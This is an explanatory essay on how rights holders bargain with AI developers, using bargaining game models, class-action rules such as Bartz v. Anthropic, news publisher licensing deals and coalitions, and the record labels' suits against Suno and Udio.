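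Ford settled on 25 October, agreeing to raise base pay by 25% by April 2028, including an 11% raise immediately, and to restore cost-of-living increases. The union sent Ford's strikers back to work before they voted on the contract, so that Ford would be building trucks while its rivals were not. Stellantis settled on 28 October for the same general raise and agreed to reopen a closed plant in Belvidere, Illinois. That evening the union extended its strike at GM to a large plant in Tennessee. GM settled on 30 October, also for 25%.

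Ford's deal hurt the two companies still holding out, as the three-carmaker example predicts, and left them little to argue about on wages. But in the two days before Ford settled, the union had also shut two very profitable plants, a Stellantis pickup plant in Michigan and a GM plant in Texas that made its largest SUVs. The closures may have mattered as much as the precedent. The precedent also reassured each company, since a raise is easier to accept when competitors have to pay it too. Toyota, Honda and Hyundai soon announced raises at their non-union American plants, whose workers had paid nothing towards the strike.

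These unions all settled with one employer at a time while keeping their members together. A coalition that wants to play AI developers off against one another would have to do the same, because the developers can divide its members if they sign individually.

### Bargaining without an elected agent

Employees of American AI developers could vote for a union and gain the protections of the 1935 Act, though only over pay, hours and working conditions. Most other groups that make demands of developers have no similar law. For example, no law lets a majority of newspapers or authors elect an agent that binds the rest. The Danish publishers' organisation represents only publishers that chose to join.

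A developer also has no general duty to bargain. J.I. Case had to negotiate with its workers' union, but OpenAI was free to tell the Danish publishers that it would not prioritise their country. A developer with licences from three quarters of a country's newspapers could refuse to discuss joint terms while those licences last, as J.I. Case tried to do.

Nothing forbids individual deals with publishers. A developer may offer a newspaper extra money to leave a coalition, as Medo did with its workers, and need not resume bargaining with the coalition even if the offer breaks it up. Publishers who try to prevent this by agreeing on prices risk breaking antitrust law, which exempts employees who bargain together but generally not independent businesses. Film writers can strike because they are employees, unlike novelists who sell their work to a publisher.

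It would be hard even to define a bargaining unit for campaign groups. Union members can vote on a contract, and dissenters can sue if the union represents them unfairly. The child-safety advocates who thought Common Sense Media's measure with OpenAI was too weak had no vote on its terms, and Common Sense had no duty to represent them.

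## Class actions and mass settlements

American authors cannot elect a union to bargain for them, but a court can let one case cover hundreds of thousands of them. In a class action, one or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone who has the same kind of claim. In federal court, a judge must first certify the class under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires, among other things, that the claims raise common questions and that the named plaintiffs will represent the others fairly.

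Members of a class seeking money must receive notice and a chance to opt out, which means leaving the class and keeping the right to sue alone. A member who does nothing stays in, and the outcome binds her even if she never read the notice. The named plaintiffs cannot settle for everyone unless a judge holds a hearing and finds the terms "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

A publishers' coalition must persuade each member to join, whereas a class action includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out. Most people with small claims do nothing, so they remain in the class.

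### Ten authors and one legal bill

Without a class, a defendant can easily divide plaintiffs who share their legal costs. Rutkowski and Stremitzer's *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs* gives an example in which two plaintiffs would together win $6 at trial and spend $4 on legal costs, leaving each with $1. If one settles, the other would collect $3 and pay the whole $4, so she drops her suit. The defendant can therefore pay one plaintiff just over $1 and the other almost nothing.

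Che and Spier worked out the general case. Suppose *N* plaintiffs have total damages of *D*, and a trial costs them *C* however many of them take part. A defendant that makes all its offers at once, in public, should offer plaintiff number *i*

max(0, *D*/*N* − *C*/*i*)

which is what that plaintiff would clear at trial alongside *i* − 1 others. Take ten authors with damages of $1 million each and a trial that costs $4 million. The tenth author gets $600,000, as much as she would clear if all ten went to trial, so she accepts. The ninth knows this and expects to share the bill among nine, so he accepts about $556,000. The offers keep falling until the fifth author gets $200,000. The other four could only just pay for a trial out of their damages, so they settle for nothing. The ten authors get about $2.6 million in all, although they could have cleared $6 million together.

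This works even if the authors can talk and agree on a plan, as long as they cannot pay each other. If the defendant approaches them one at a time, all ten get nothing, because the first author can see that the later ones will settle and leave her with a $4 million bill for a $1 million claim. Letting the authors name their own prices does not help. The defendant can reject the three highest demands, because three authors cannot afford a trial, so each author undercuts the others until they all ask for nothing.

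Che and Spier found three ways for plaintiffs to recover the full $6 million when the offers come all at once. The plaintiffs can agree that all of them accept or none do, commit to refusing unequal offers, or pay each other to stay in. A class action resembles the first, since one decision covers everyone, though a judge approves the settlement and the members do not vote on it.

Equal treatment fails when the defendant makes offers one at a time. In the two-plaintiff example, the defendant offers the first plaintiff nothing. If she accepts, the second must also get nothing and cannot afford to sue. If she refuses, the defendant has no earlier settlement to match, so it can pay the second plaintiff $1 and leave the first unable to afford a suit alone. She therefore accepts the offer of nothing.

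Some real plaintiffs are in a stronger position than this. A large publisher may have a claim worth enough to cover the cost of its own trial, and American copyright law allows a court to make the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

### Buying out the named plaintiff

A class action depends on its named plaintiff until a judge certifies the class. Jose Gomez received a text message advertising the US Navy and said he had never agreed to get it. The marketing company Campbell-Ewald had arranged to send the message to more than 100,000 people. Gomez sued on behalf of a class under a law that allows $500 to $1,500 per message. The company offered him $1,503 per message plus his court costs, and when he did not accept, it argued that he had nothing left to sue over. If that argument had succeeded, the company could have ended a case potentially worth more than $50 million for about $1,500, and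 done the same to the next person who sued.

In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a settlement offer the plaintiff does not accept has no legal effect. The Court left open whether a company could end the case by depositing the full sum in an account payable to the plaintiff. A federal appeals court rejected that tactic a few months later in a case against the insurer Allstate.

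The ruling does not stop a named plaintiff from settling her own claim before the class is certified. Since 2003, Rule 23 has required a judge's approval only for settling the claims of a class. The other members of the proposed class keep their claims, and one of them can replace her as named plaintiff. Under a 1974 Supreme Court ruling, the time limits on their individual claims stop running while the class action is pending.

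A class also faces holdouts after it reaches a settlement. A member who objects can appeal and delay everyone's payment, and some objectors have done so to get paid for withdrawing. Since 2018, Rule 23 has required a court to approve any payment for dropping an objection or an appeal.

### Reverse auctions

Several law firms sometimes file overlapping class actions for the same people, and the defendant can choose which firm to settle with. Once a judge approves that settlement, it binds every member who has not opted out, and the other firms' cases end. Lawyers call this a reverse auction because the firms compete by accepting lower settlements. Plaintiff Magazine's *Negotiating the reverse auction in class-action cases* describes it as a prisoner's dilemma.

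Suppose two firms have each sued a developer on behalf of the same authors. A fair settlement would be $100 million, and the lawyers would get a quarter of any settlement. If both firms insist on $100 million and share the work, each earns $12.5 million. If one settles for $80 million without telling the other, it earns $20 million and the other earns nothing. If both offer to settle for $80 million, each has an even chance of getting the deal, worth $10 million on average. Each firm therefore earns more by undercutting, whatever the other does. Once both offer $80 million, each has the same reason to go down to $60 million. After fees, the authors' share falls from $75 million to $60 million, and then to $45 million.

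The authors may not know this is happening, because the developer is dividing their lawyers. Judges can prevent it by choosing one firm early on to negotiate for the whole class, or by refusing to approve a low settlement. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago overturned the approval of a settlement over tax-refund loans, partly because it suspected a reverse auction. Judges also look for signs that the lawyers put their own interests ahead of the class's, such as a promise by the defendant not to challenge their fees, or a term that returns unclaimed money to the defendant.

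### Most-favoured-nation clauses

An early settler may fear that someone who waits will get more. A most-favoured-nation clause, like the one in the actors' interim agreements, removes this fear by giving the early settler any better terms that later settlers win. Such clauses usually hurt the coalition members who have not yet settled, although members might expect them to help everyone by spreading the best terms.

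Suppose nine of ten publishers have each settled with a developer for $5 million, with a most-favoured-nation clause. The tenth has a stronger case. A trial against it would cost the developer $8 million in expected damages and legal fees, and the publisher would expect to clear $6 million. Without the clause, both would gain from settling for anything between $6 million and $8 million, so they might agree on $7 million. With the clause, paying the tenth publisher $7 million would also mean paying each of the other nine another $2 million. The total cost would be $25 million, so the developer prefers a trial. The most it will offer is

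*s* + (*t* − *s*)/(*n* + 1)

where *s* is the price the early settlers got, *t* is what a trial would cost the developer and *n* is the number of early settlers. Here that comes to $5.3 million. The publisher refuses it, and the two sides go through a trial that both would rather have avoided. The clause protects the early settlers from regret, but it earns them nothing extra, because the developer never raises its offer.

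A defendant may therefore be happy to grant the clause. The economist Kathryn Spier argued in 2003 that the clause commits a defendant not to improve its offers later, so plaintiffs who might have waited for more settle early. Che and Spier write that it creates "artificial" links between the plaintiffs' claims. Early settlement saves the plaintiffs legal costs too, so some of them may gain.

The American states' lawsuits against the cigarette companies show that most-favoured-nation clauses can also fail to hold down later offers. Mississippi settled in July 1997, Florida in August and Texas in January 1998, and all three settlements included such a clause. Minnesota settled in May 1998, after more than three months of trial, for about $6.1 billion and on better terms. The companies then had to pay roughly $550 million more to Mississippi, $1.7 billion more to Florida and $2.3 billion more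 to Texas. The clauses raised the cost of settling with Minnesota by about 75%, but the companies still preferred this to a verdict. The other 46 states settled together in November 1998 for about $206 billion over 25 years.

Minnesota got its terms because the companies had so much to fear from the jury. They would probably have refused a remaining member with a weaker case much more firmly. Such a member might do better to wait for the clauses to expire, if they have an expiry date, or to ask for something they do not cover.

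### Participation thresholds

A defendant that pays a large sum usually wants to end the litigation, which may continue if the strongest claimants stay out. If no class binds them, the defendant can insist on a participation threshold, as a patent pool can. The drug company Merck did this in November 2007, when it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to people who said its painkiller Vioxx had caused heart attacks and strokes. Merck had won most of the trials, but tens of thousands of cases remained. It could withdraw unless 85% of eligible claimants accepted.

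There were around 50,000 claimants, so a law firm that represented just over 7,500 of them could have blocked the deal and demanded extra money for its clients. The agreement made this difficult by requiring lawyers who joined to recommend the settlement to all their eligible clients and, as far as professional rules allowed, to stop representing anyone who refused. More than 99% of claimants accepted. *Consent versus Closure* (Erichson and Zipursky, 2011) objects that such terms put improper pressure on clients. A claimant who refused could lose both her lawyer and the other plaintiffs who might have shared the costs, which made her outside option much worse.

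The opioid settlements also used a sliding scale. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest American drug distributors offered up to $26 billion to end lawsuits by states, counties and cities over addictive painkillers. The companies could withdraw if too few governments joined. A large part of each state's money depended on how many of its counties and cities gave up their own claims, which gave states a reason to press local governments to sign. About 90% of the eligible local governments joined, and the companies went ahead with the deal in February 2022.

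Under a sliding scale, every signature adds some value but few are decisive, so a holdout has less room to demand extra money. A party with a strong case can still do better alone. Washington State refused the distributors' offer, took them to trial and settled for $518 million in May 2022, which its attorney general said was more than the joint deal would have paid.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The following summer, Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). He certified a class that covered only the pirated copies. A book qualified if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered the copyright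 in time, and 482,460 books met both conditions.

For most infringements of such books, American law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per book, with the top rate reserved for wilful infringement. A loss at trial could have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the class certification, which would have left most authors with claims too small to pursue on their own. In August 2025 the two sides settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

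Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement with Anthropic on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes that success at trial was not assured and that the sum per book was four times the usual minimum. It finds no sign of collusion. No unclaimed money goes back to Anthropic, and the company kept its right to challenge the lawyers' fees.

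Only 350 owners validly opted out of the Anthropic settlement by the deadline, removing 1,802 books, less than 0.4% of the total. By mid-April, owners had claimed 91.3% of the books. About 40,000 were still unclaimed, and their owners stood to lose the right to sue without being paid. Merck had to persuade claimants individually to reach 85% participation, while Anthropic settled almost all the claims because owners were bound unless they opted out.

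The judge also refused most of the late requests to leave, including one from an entertainment lawyer who had waited until 30 June. She said allowing it would undermine the settlement's finality. She made exceptions for the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke, and her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells, who never received a notice.

Despite the size of the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, the authors released only claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books as input for its AI. They can still sue over what its models produce and over anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must also destroy its pirated copies of their books. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that the most substantial objections came from people whose books were not covered. The judge held that they had no standing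 to object, but they keep their claims.

*Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams, describes how the settlement money was divided. The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million. The judge awarded them about $101.6 million, which left roughly $3,127 for each claimed book. Authors and publishers usually split this equally if their contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 books on the list, could expect about $21 million.

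Textbooks have no default split, so textbook authors must rely on their contracts. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that a textbook authors' association asked the court to recognise the burden on authors, who have fewer resources than publishers. The class members had a joint claim against Anthropic, but authors and publishers still had different interests.

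Outside law firms brought two appeals over fees in August, and a class member whose objection had failed filed a late appeal. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that the class's lawyers and Anthropic nevertheless agreed in September that the settlement had taken effect, unless a court allowed a late appeal to proceed. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first payments, of $2,203.56 a book, began in the week of 23 November and covered nearly 450,000 books whose owners agreed on how to split the money.

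These payments were about 70% of the total. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay its last instalment, but its stock market listing in November made the remaining $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

### The authors who left

Authors who opted out to win more for themselves are holdouts, but they could not block the settlement or demand payment from Anthropic for signing, so they had to sue. In its post *The Opt-Outs Strike Back*, Writer Beware estimated that the suits filed so far represented about a third of the authors who had opted out.

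The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic and several other AI companies in December 2025. They chose not to bring a class action, arguing that class settlements let companies extinguish thousands of valuable claims cheaply. A judge has since separated most of the other companies from the case. The Bartz court had already faulted ClaimsHero, the firm that recruited the authors, for advertising that did not make clear that signing up meant leaving the class. PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the plaintiffs agreed to hold private mediation by June 2027, a routine step that does not mean a settlement is near.

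Daniel Gilbert, who co-wrote a book on hacking the game *World of Warcraft*, is suing in Massachusetts without a lawyer. He also wants to keep his publisher, Wiley, from taking half of anything he wins. Under the settlement, if one owner of a book opts out, the book is excluded for all its owners, so Gilbert's opting out also ended Wiley's claim.

The largest suit, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, now has 102 plaintiffs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026) summarises the company's arguments for dismissal. Anthropic says the plaintiffs sued too late, and that the earlier class action did not pause the time limit for some of their claims because it did not include those claims. It also says that eight of their books are part of the settlement and that 67 have copyrights registered to someone else. The court had not ruled by October.

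Whether an author gains by leaving the class depends on the size of the award she wins. Suppose the settlement would have paid her $3,127 for her book. If she sues, wins the maximum of $150,000, and pays her lawyers 40%, she keeps $90,000, so a 3.5% chance of that award would be worth about as much as the settlement. If she wins the $750 minimum, she receives less than she would have from the settlement. Her possible gain also depends on sharing legal costs with others, as Che and Spier's model would predict. The judge in Bartz accepted that the class's lawyers had done, or would do, about $27 million worth of work, more than any author could have paid to sue over a single book.

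### What other authors can expect from other developers

The settlement released claims against Anthropic alone, so an author who took the money can still sue another developer over the same book, and her legal rights against that developer are unchanged. The settlement could affect her bargaining position only through the price it set, the information it revealed, and any change in how willing authors and lawyers are to sue.

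Authors whose registered books other developers took from pirate libraries are probably in a stronger position now, because they can quote the $3,000 a book that Anthropic paid. Anthropic paid it even after winning the argument about training, which suggests that the company feared a trial over how it got the books. ClaimsHero has told writers that more than 1,000 authors and publishers have signed up to potentially pursue similar claims, though Writer Beware knew of only one case ClaimsHero had brought. Charles Graeber, one of the named plaintiffs, told NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that he was proud that authors "could actually hold together as a class", though he hesitated to call the result an all-out win.

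Other developers can cite the settlement's price of $3,000 per book against these authors. It is only 2% of the legal maximum, but a judge has called it fair, so a developer facing a strong case could argue that no book is worth more. The settlement also ended Anthropic's appeal against the certification of the class. A ruling for the authors would have strengthened their position against every developer in the region the court covers, and a ruling for Anthropic would have weakened it.

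The settlement did much less for other authors. It set no price for training on books that a developer bought legally, and Alsup's ruling suggests developers may owe nothing for such training. It also paid nothing for unregistered books, and owners who register too late generally cannot get the $750 statutory minimum.

No other developer seems to have settled with a class of authors since then. Whether one does will depend partly on whether law firms still want to bring these cases. The judge in Bartz refused to pay the lawyers a fixed percentage of the settlement because she thought it would give them a windfall. Firms may now expect to earn less from a billion-dollar settlement. But the fee still came to about 3.75 times the value of the lawyers' hours, so suing another developer probably remains worthwhile.

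## News publishers, authors and musicians: what separate AI deals did

News publishers have no union and, in most cases, no class action to bind them, so most have dealt with AI developers individually. The Associated Press, an American news agency, was the first, licensing part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023. In December OpenAI signed a deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and Politico. Two weeks later the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

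Deals and lawsuits have multiplied since then. In 2024 OpenAI signed deals with Le Monde in France, Prisa in Spain, the Financial Times in Britain and News Corp in the United States. That same year, eight newspapers controlled by the investment firm Alden Global Capital and a group of Canadian news organisations sued it. By October 2026 OpenAI had around 20 deals with publishers and faced a similar number of active lawsuits, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026). Several of the suits come from groups of publishers. The group that sued in June owns nearly 400 newspapers, according to the Irish Sun's *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*.

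Most prices stay secret. The best-known exceptions all involve large publishers.

| Publisher | Developer | Year signed | Reported price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | 2023 | more than $10 million |
| News Corp | OpenAI | 2024 | about $50 million, partly in credits |
| New York Times | Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million |
| News Corp | Meta | 2026 | up to $50 million |

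The Axel Springer price comes from a source cited in the Columbia Journalism Review. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the Amazon price, and Tobitt reported the Meta price. The figure for News Corp and OpenAI is the reported five-year total divided equally across the five years.

### Signing with one developer and suing another

A publisher can sell the same article to every developer, so it can settle early with one and keep fighting another. The *New York Times* lets Amazon train its models on *Times* articles and show summaries and short excerpts of them in products such as the Alexa voice assistant. But the *Times* is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, an AI search company. News Corp sells to OpenAI and Meta, while two of its subsidiaries have sued Perplexity. Folha announced a deal with Google shortly before it settled with OpenAI.

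Publishers therefore form a separate coalition against each developer, and a deal with one developer need not weaken the coalition against another. The Amazon deal may even have strengthened the *Times* against OpenAI. The newspaper spent about $11 million on its AI lawsuits in 2024, and Amazon's reported annual fee is about twice that. News Corp's two deals also suggest that selling to one developer does not lower the price the next will pay, since Meta agreed to pay up to roughly what OpenAI was already paying.

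### One deal per country

Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google employee, noticed that OpenAI seems to sign one publisher per country. The pattern fits Germany, Spain and Brazil, but not Britain, where OpenAI has signed both the Financial Times and the Guardian, or the United States, where it has signed a news agency, several magazine groups and the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*. It fit France until November 2026, when Le Figaro signed, more than two and a half years after Le Monde. The exceptions are mostly large markets, where a second publisher can offer something the first does not.

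Where the pattern holds, publishers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country has three newspapers, and OpenAI will pay $10 million to one of them. If they bargained together, they could get $18 million, or $6 million each. If a paper expects the other two to hold out, it can sign alone and earn $10 million instead of $6 million. If it expects them to rush for the deal, it should rush too, because a one-in-three chance of $10 million is better than nothing. All three therefore rush, and each can expect an average of $3.3 million.

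Other developers buy differently. Chinnappa told the Reuters Institute that Google signs a handful more publishers per country, and that Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. If any publisher can enter a marketplace, publishers do not have to compete to be the one a developer signs, but the developer can buy from whichever publisher charges least.

### Three ways to act together

Publishers have set up three main kinds of joint organisation, which differ in how much each member gives up.

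| | SPUR | RSL Collective | Danish organisation (DPCMO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Technical standards and a licensing framework | One licence at a single price | One negotiator and one lawsuit |
| What a member can do alone | Sign any deal | Withdraw content or stay out of a particular licence | Stay out of an agreement or sign its own, under the early statutes |
| Size | More than 80 members in over 20 countries | About 1,500 media members | 99% of the Danish news industry |
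| Payment from large AI developers | Leaves this to members | Licence not yet active | None from OpenAI |

SPUR asks the least of its members. The *New York Times*, The Economist and Agence France-Presse joined in October 2026, when its membership roughly doubled, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). SPUR has published a standard format in which AI agents would record and report their use of articles. These reports could help members even if they bargain separately, because a publisher can justify a price if it knows how often a chatbot uses its work.

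Several of SPUR's founding members had already settled with OpenAI, including the Financial Times, the Guardian and the Associated Press. They still have good reason to strengthen the coalition, because they will have to bargain again when their licences expire. But because members can still sign deals alone, a long membership list is weak evidence of which publishers would refuse a deal. Columbia Journalism Review's *To survive the AI age, publishers are finally working together* raises a related worry about whether SPUR should admit publishers such as the *Washington Post*, whose owner, Jeff Bezos, has made part of his fortune from AI.

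The RSL Collective would sell AI companies one blanket licence to all the content its members contribute. RSL stands for Really Simple Licensing, a standard file that a website can post to tell visiting bots its terms. Members include the Guardian, the Associated Press and Reddit. They could withdraw specific content at any time and opt out of a licence with a particular company.

A blanket licence can lose its most valuable members if they are free to opt out. Suppose four publishers' archives would earn $10 million, $6 million, $4 million and $4 million if sold separately, and a joint licence would earn the same $24 million, shared equally. The first publisher would get $6 million from the joint licence, so it leaves. The other three would then share $14 million, about $4.7 million each, so the second leaves too, and only the two least valuable members remain. Sharing the money by use would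 prevent this. ProRata, a smaller AI company, already does something similar. It gives publishers half the advertising revenue from its search tool, in proportion to how much of each answer came from their work.

### What Danish unity achieved

The early statutes of the Danish organisation, DPCMO, gave members a good deal of freedom, although it looks like the strictest of the three. DPCMO's *Vedtægter* (its articles of association) make its mandate non-exclusive and let a member stay out of any agreement or make its own. A member that rejects a licence or a lawsuit can leave on two weeks' notice. The board can expel a member for disloyalty, but if the member appeals, four fifths of the votes must confirm the decision. Those rules covered search engines and social media, and DPCMO's mandate grew to include AI companies in 2024. If the same rules apply to AI, no contract prevents a Danish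 newspaper from signing its own deal with OpenAI.

No publisher had left DPCMO, the Danish publishers' collective bargaining group, to sign a separate AI deal when the Reuters Institute reported on the group in 2026. DataEthics.eu contrasts this with other countries, where some publishers accept short licences and the technology companies bet that the rest will follow for very little money. Danish publishers deal with one another constantly, which should discourage any of them from leaving first. OpenAI also told DPCMO that it would not prioritise Denmark, so perhaps no Danish publisher has had a tempting offer to refuse.

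Bargaining together has brought Danish publishers some results. Writing in the Taipei Times (2025), their group's director, Karen Rønde, listed interim licences with all the search engines on the Danish market, including Google and Bing. The licences cover the short extracts in search results. They are still interim because Google and the publishers disagree about what the material is worth. Apple refused to license articles for its news app. The publishers reported it to the police, and Apple withdrew the app from Denmark, which ended the unpaid use but earned the publishers nothing.

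DPCMO threatened in April 2024 to sue OpenAI if it did not make a group deal. According to Rønde, OpenAI's lawyer replied that further communication would not be productive. The culture minister appointed a mediator in February 2025. When announcing the lawsuit in February 2026, Rønde said the mediator had stepped down because OpenAI would not take part. OpenAI, however, told Euronews in 2025 that it had already held direct talks and, as a result, did not use the members' articles for training or search results. It had agreed in June 2024 to remove them from its training sets.

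If OpenAI can do that and still sell a good chatbot, threatening to withhold the articles gives publishers little bargaining power. DPCMO's lawsuit therefore focuses on past conduct, alleging that OpenAI trained on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024 and that publishers had no way to opt out until at least the summer of 2023.

DPCMO is also in a dispute with LinkedIn. The Danish culture agency's *Sag nr. 126* records that the group asked a tribunal for at least 5% of LinkedIn's relevant revenue, and no less than 10 million kroner (about $1.5 million) a year. Even if publishers' demands are modest for such a large company, it may prefer to fight them if it expects publishers in every other country to ask for the same.

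The largest Danish publisher takes a risk by staying in the group. Suppose OpenAI would have paid it $2 million a year for a separate deal, and it would get a quarter of any joint licence. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a joint licence, that licence must be worth more than $16 million a year to justify waiting. A small local paper gives up almost nothing by waiting, since OpenAI would probably never have made it an offer.

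### Did early deals take money from everyone else?

In an August 2024 blog post, Weinberg argued that large publishers were rushing ahead of others to take the available licensing money. They can sue and make a public fuss, so they get far more than their small contribution to a model would justify. Because the terms are secret, independent artists cannot cite the prices in these deals.

His argument about secrecy is convincing. Only a few prices have leaked, and lump sums like News Corp's are hard for a small publisher to use as a benchmark. Amazon pays Reach, which owns the *Mirror*, according to use. Smaller publishers could apply such a rate to their own articles if they knew it.

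The first few publishers to sign do not appear to have used up a fixed budget. Meta, Amazon and Google all began paying news publishers under AI deals after OpenAI's first ones, and OpenAI was still signing publishers in late 2026.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters and most non-English-language publishers as effectively absent from the market. They might have been left out even if no large publisher had signed a separate deal, because developers can easily replace a small paper's articles. But a joint licence could have given them a share of the market, and each large publisher that signs alone makes such a licence less likely.

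The early settlers may also have gained less than they hoped. Brookings reports that readers of AI answers initially clicked through to licensed publishers much more often than to others. By the last quarter of 2025, click-through rates from AI systems had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level, and that advantage had almost disappeared. Publishers without deals still got fewer clicks, but their rate had fallen by a smaller proportion.

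The deals also did not reduce support for the lawsuits. Most of the publishers that signed with OpenAI had never sued it, so the plaintiffs lost no money or witnesses when those publishers signed. The number of suits kept growing, and USA Today joined in October 2026. The plaintiffs may be helping publishers that have not sued. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that newly unsealed material from the *Times* case could strengthen publishers in licensing talks. A publisher that uses this evidence to get a better price benefits from the case without sharing the *Times*'s legal costs.

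### A licence as evidence in court

Separate deals could help the remaining publishers most by weakening OpenAI's legal defence. OpenAI argues that training on articles is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying, which favours the copier if the use is "transformative" (does something new with the work), and the harm to the market for the work. If publishers regularly sell licences for AI training, a developer that trains without one costs them sales.

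Developers reply that this reasoning is circular, because a publisher loses a licence fee only if the law requires a licence, which is what the court has to decide.

The federal appeals court in New York, whose rulings bind the judge in the *Times* case, has ruled on whether lost licence fees count against fair use. In 1994 it held that photocopying of journal articles by scientists at the oil company Texaco was not fair use, partly because publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold permission to copy. It limited this argument to markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In 2006 it held that a copyright owner cannot count lost licence fees for a transformative use. The existing AI licences may therefore matter a lot if the judge finds that training is not transformative, and very little if he finds that it is.

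Trial judges elsewhere have disagreed. In 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and another California judge, in a case against Meta, refused to count lost fees for training licences. That year a Delaware judge did count the potential market for AI training data, in a case against a company that had copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival research tool.

A licence's usefulness as evidence depends partly on what it covers. Weinberg predicted that developers' lawyers would write their deals as payments for convenient access, to avoid conceding that training requires permission. Google's first AI deals with publishers, in December 2025, fit his prediction, since Google described them as extensions of existing partnerships and did not mention licensing. The *Times*'s deal with Amazon is much better evidence because it explicitly covers training. The *Times* could get this evidence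 only by making a separate deal with a developer it was not suing.

Both sides have finished, or nearly finished, arguing over whether the judge should decide fair use without a trial. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' October brief. The publishers argue that a chatbot delivers news to readers just as a newspaper does, so the copying is not transformative. They add that the developers had no good reason to copy the articles, since the developers' own experts admit that the models did not need news to generalise.

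That admission may help the publishers in court, but it would hurt them at the bargaining table once the lawsuits end.

The US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, telling the court that AI training is fair use and a matter of national security (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). At the end of October, OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive briefs. It left out one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Wikimedia told the court that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers probably was not. If the judge agrees with Wikimedia, publishers will keep a strong claim to payment for current news but lose most of their claim over training.

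The ruling will change what every remaining publisher can threaten in negotiations. The plaintiffs claim infringement of 10.8 million works and argue that damages should be counted per article. If every work qualified for the usual $750 minimum, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe $8.1 billion. If the developers win, the publishers will have much weaker alternatives to a deal.

Publishers that signed early protected themselves against losing in court. News Corp, for example, keeps OpenAI's payments until 2029 whatever the court decides. Suppose a publisher could either accept $20 million for a licence or spend $10 million on a lawsuit that would bring in $100 million if it won. Suing would have the higher expected return only if the chance of winning was above 30%. But Brookings warns that publishers accepting today's terms as final may be giving up much larger claims that courts have not yet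 ruled on.

### Authors whose publishers sign for them

A publisher that makes a separate deal is also licensing other people's work. In November 2024 the book publisher HarperCollins, which News Corp owns, asked some of its authors whether it could license their books to a technology company for three years. The company would pay $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher, and authors could refuse. Authors can cite that price to other developers. It is higher than the $3,000 a book Anthropic later paid for pirated copies.

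Some publishers do not ask authors before licensing their work to AI developers. Some academics complained that they learned of Taylor & Francis's deal with Microsoft only after it was public. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, support collective bargaining by creators, but they point out that authors want to maximise their earnings while publishers want to maximise their own share. A united organisation of publishers can therefore still leave writers with little.

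### The record labels, Suno and Udio

The music industry is a second test, with far fewer sellers. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno and Udio, whose software generates songs from written prompts. They asked for up to $150,000 per recording. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. In November Warner settled with Udio and then, within a week, with Suno. At the end of 2025 Sony was still suing both companies, and Universal was still suing Suno.

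Warner, the smallest of the three major labels, was the first to settle with Suno, as one would expect if a developer starts with the label that is cheapest to sign. The deal gave Suno a licensed catalogue to train new models on, so it needed Universal and Sony less for that purpose.

But Suno's deal with Warner also benefited Universal and Sony, which gave up nothing for it. Suno announced that it would retire its existing models once it launched licensed ones in 2026, and that it would restrict downloads. The labels claimed that Suno had trained those models on recordings from all three companies, and Suno could not retire a model for Warner alone. Universal and Sony also kept their claims for past copying, because Warner could release only its own.

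Under its settlement with Universal, Udio stopped letting users download the songs they had made and planned a closed, licensed service. The download restriction also helped Sony, which had not signed, because a flood of generated songs on streaming platforms would have hurt every label.

The record companies could also bargain separately without much disadvantage. Three firms control most famous recordings, and a service that wants to offer fans remixes of well-known artists needs all three catalogues. One label therefore can't replace another for that product, whereas newspapers are mostly interchangeable.

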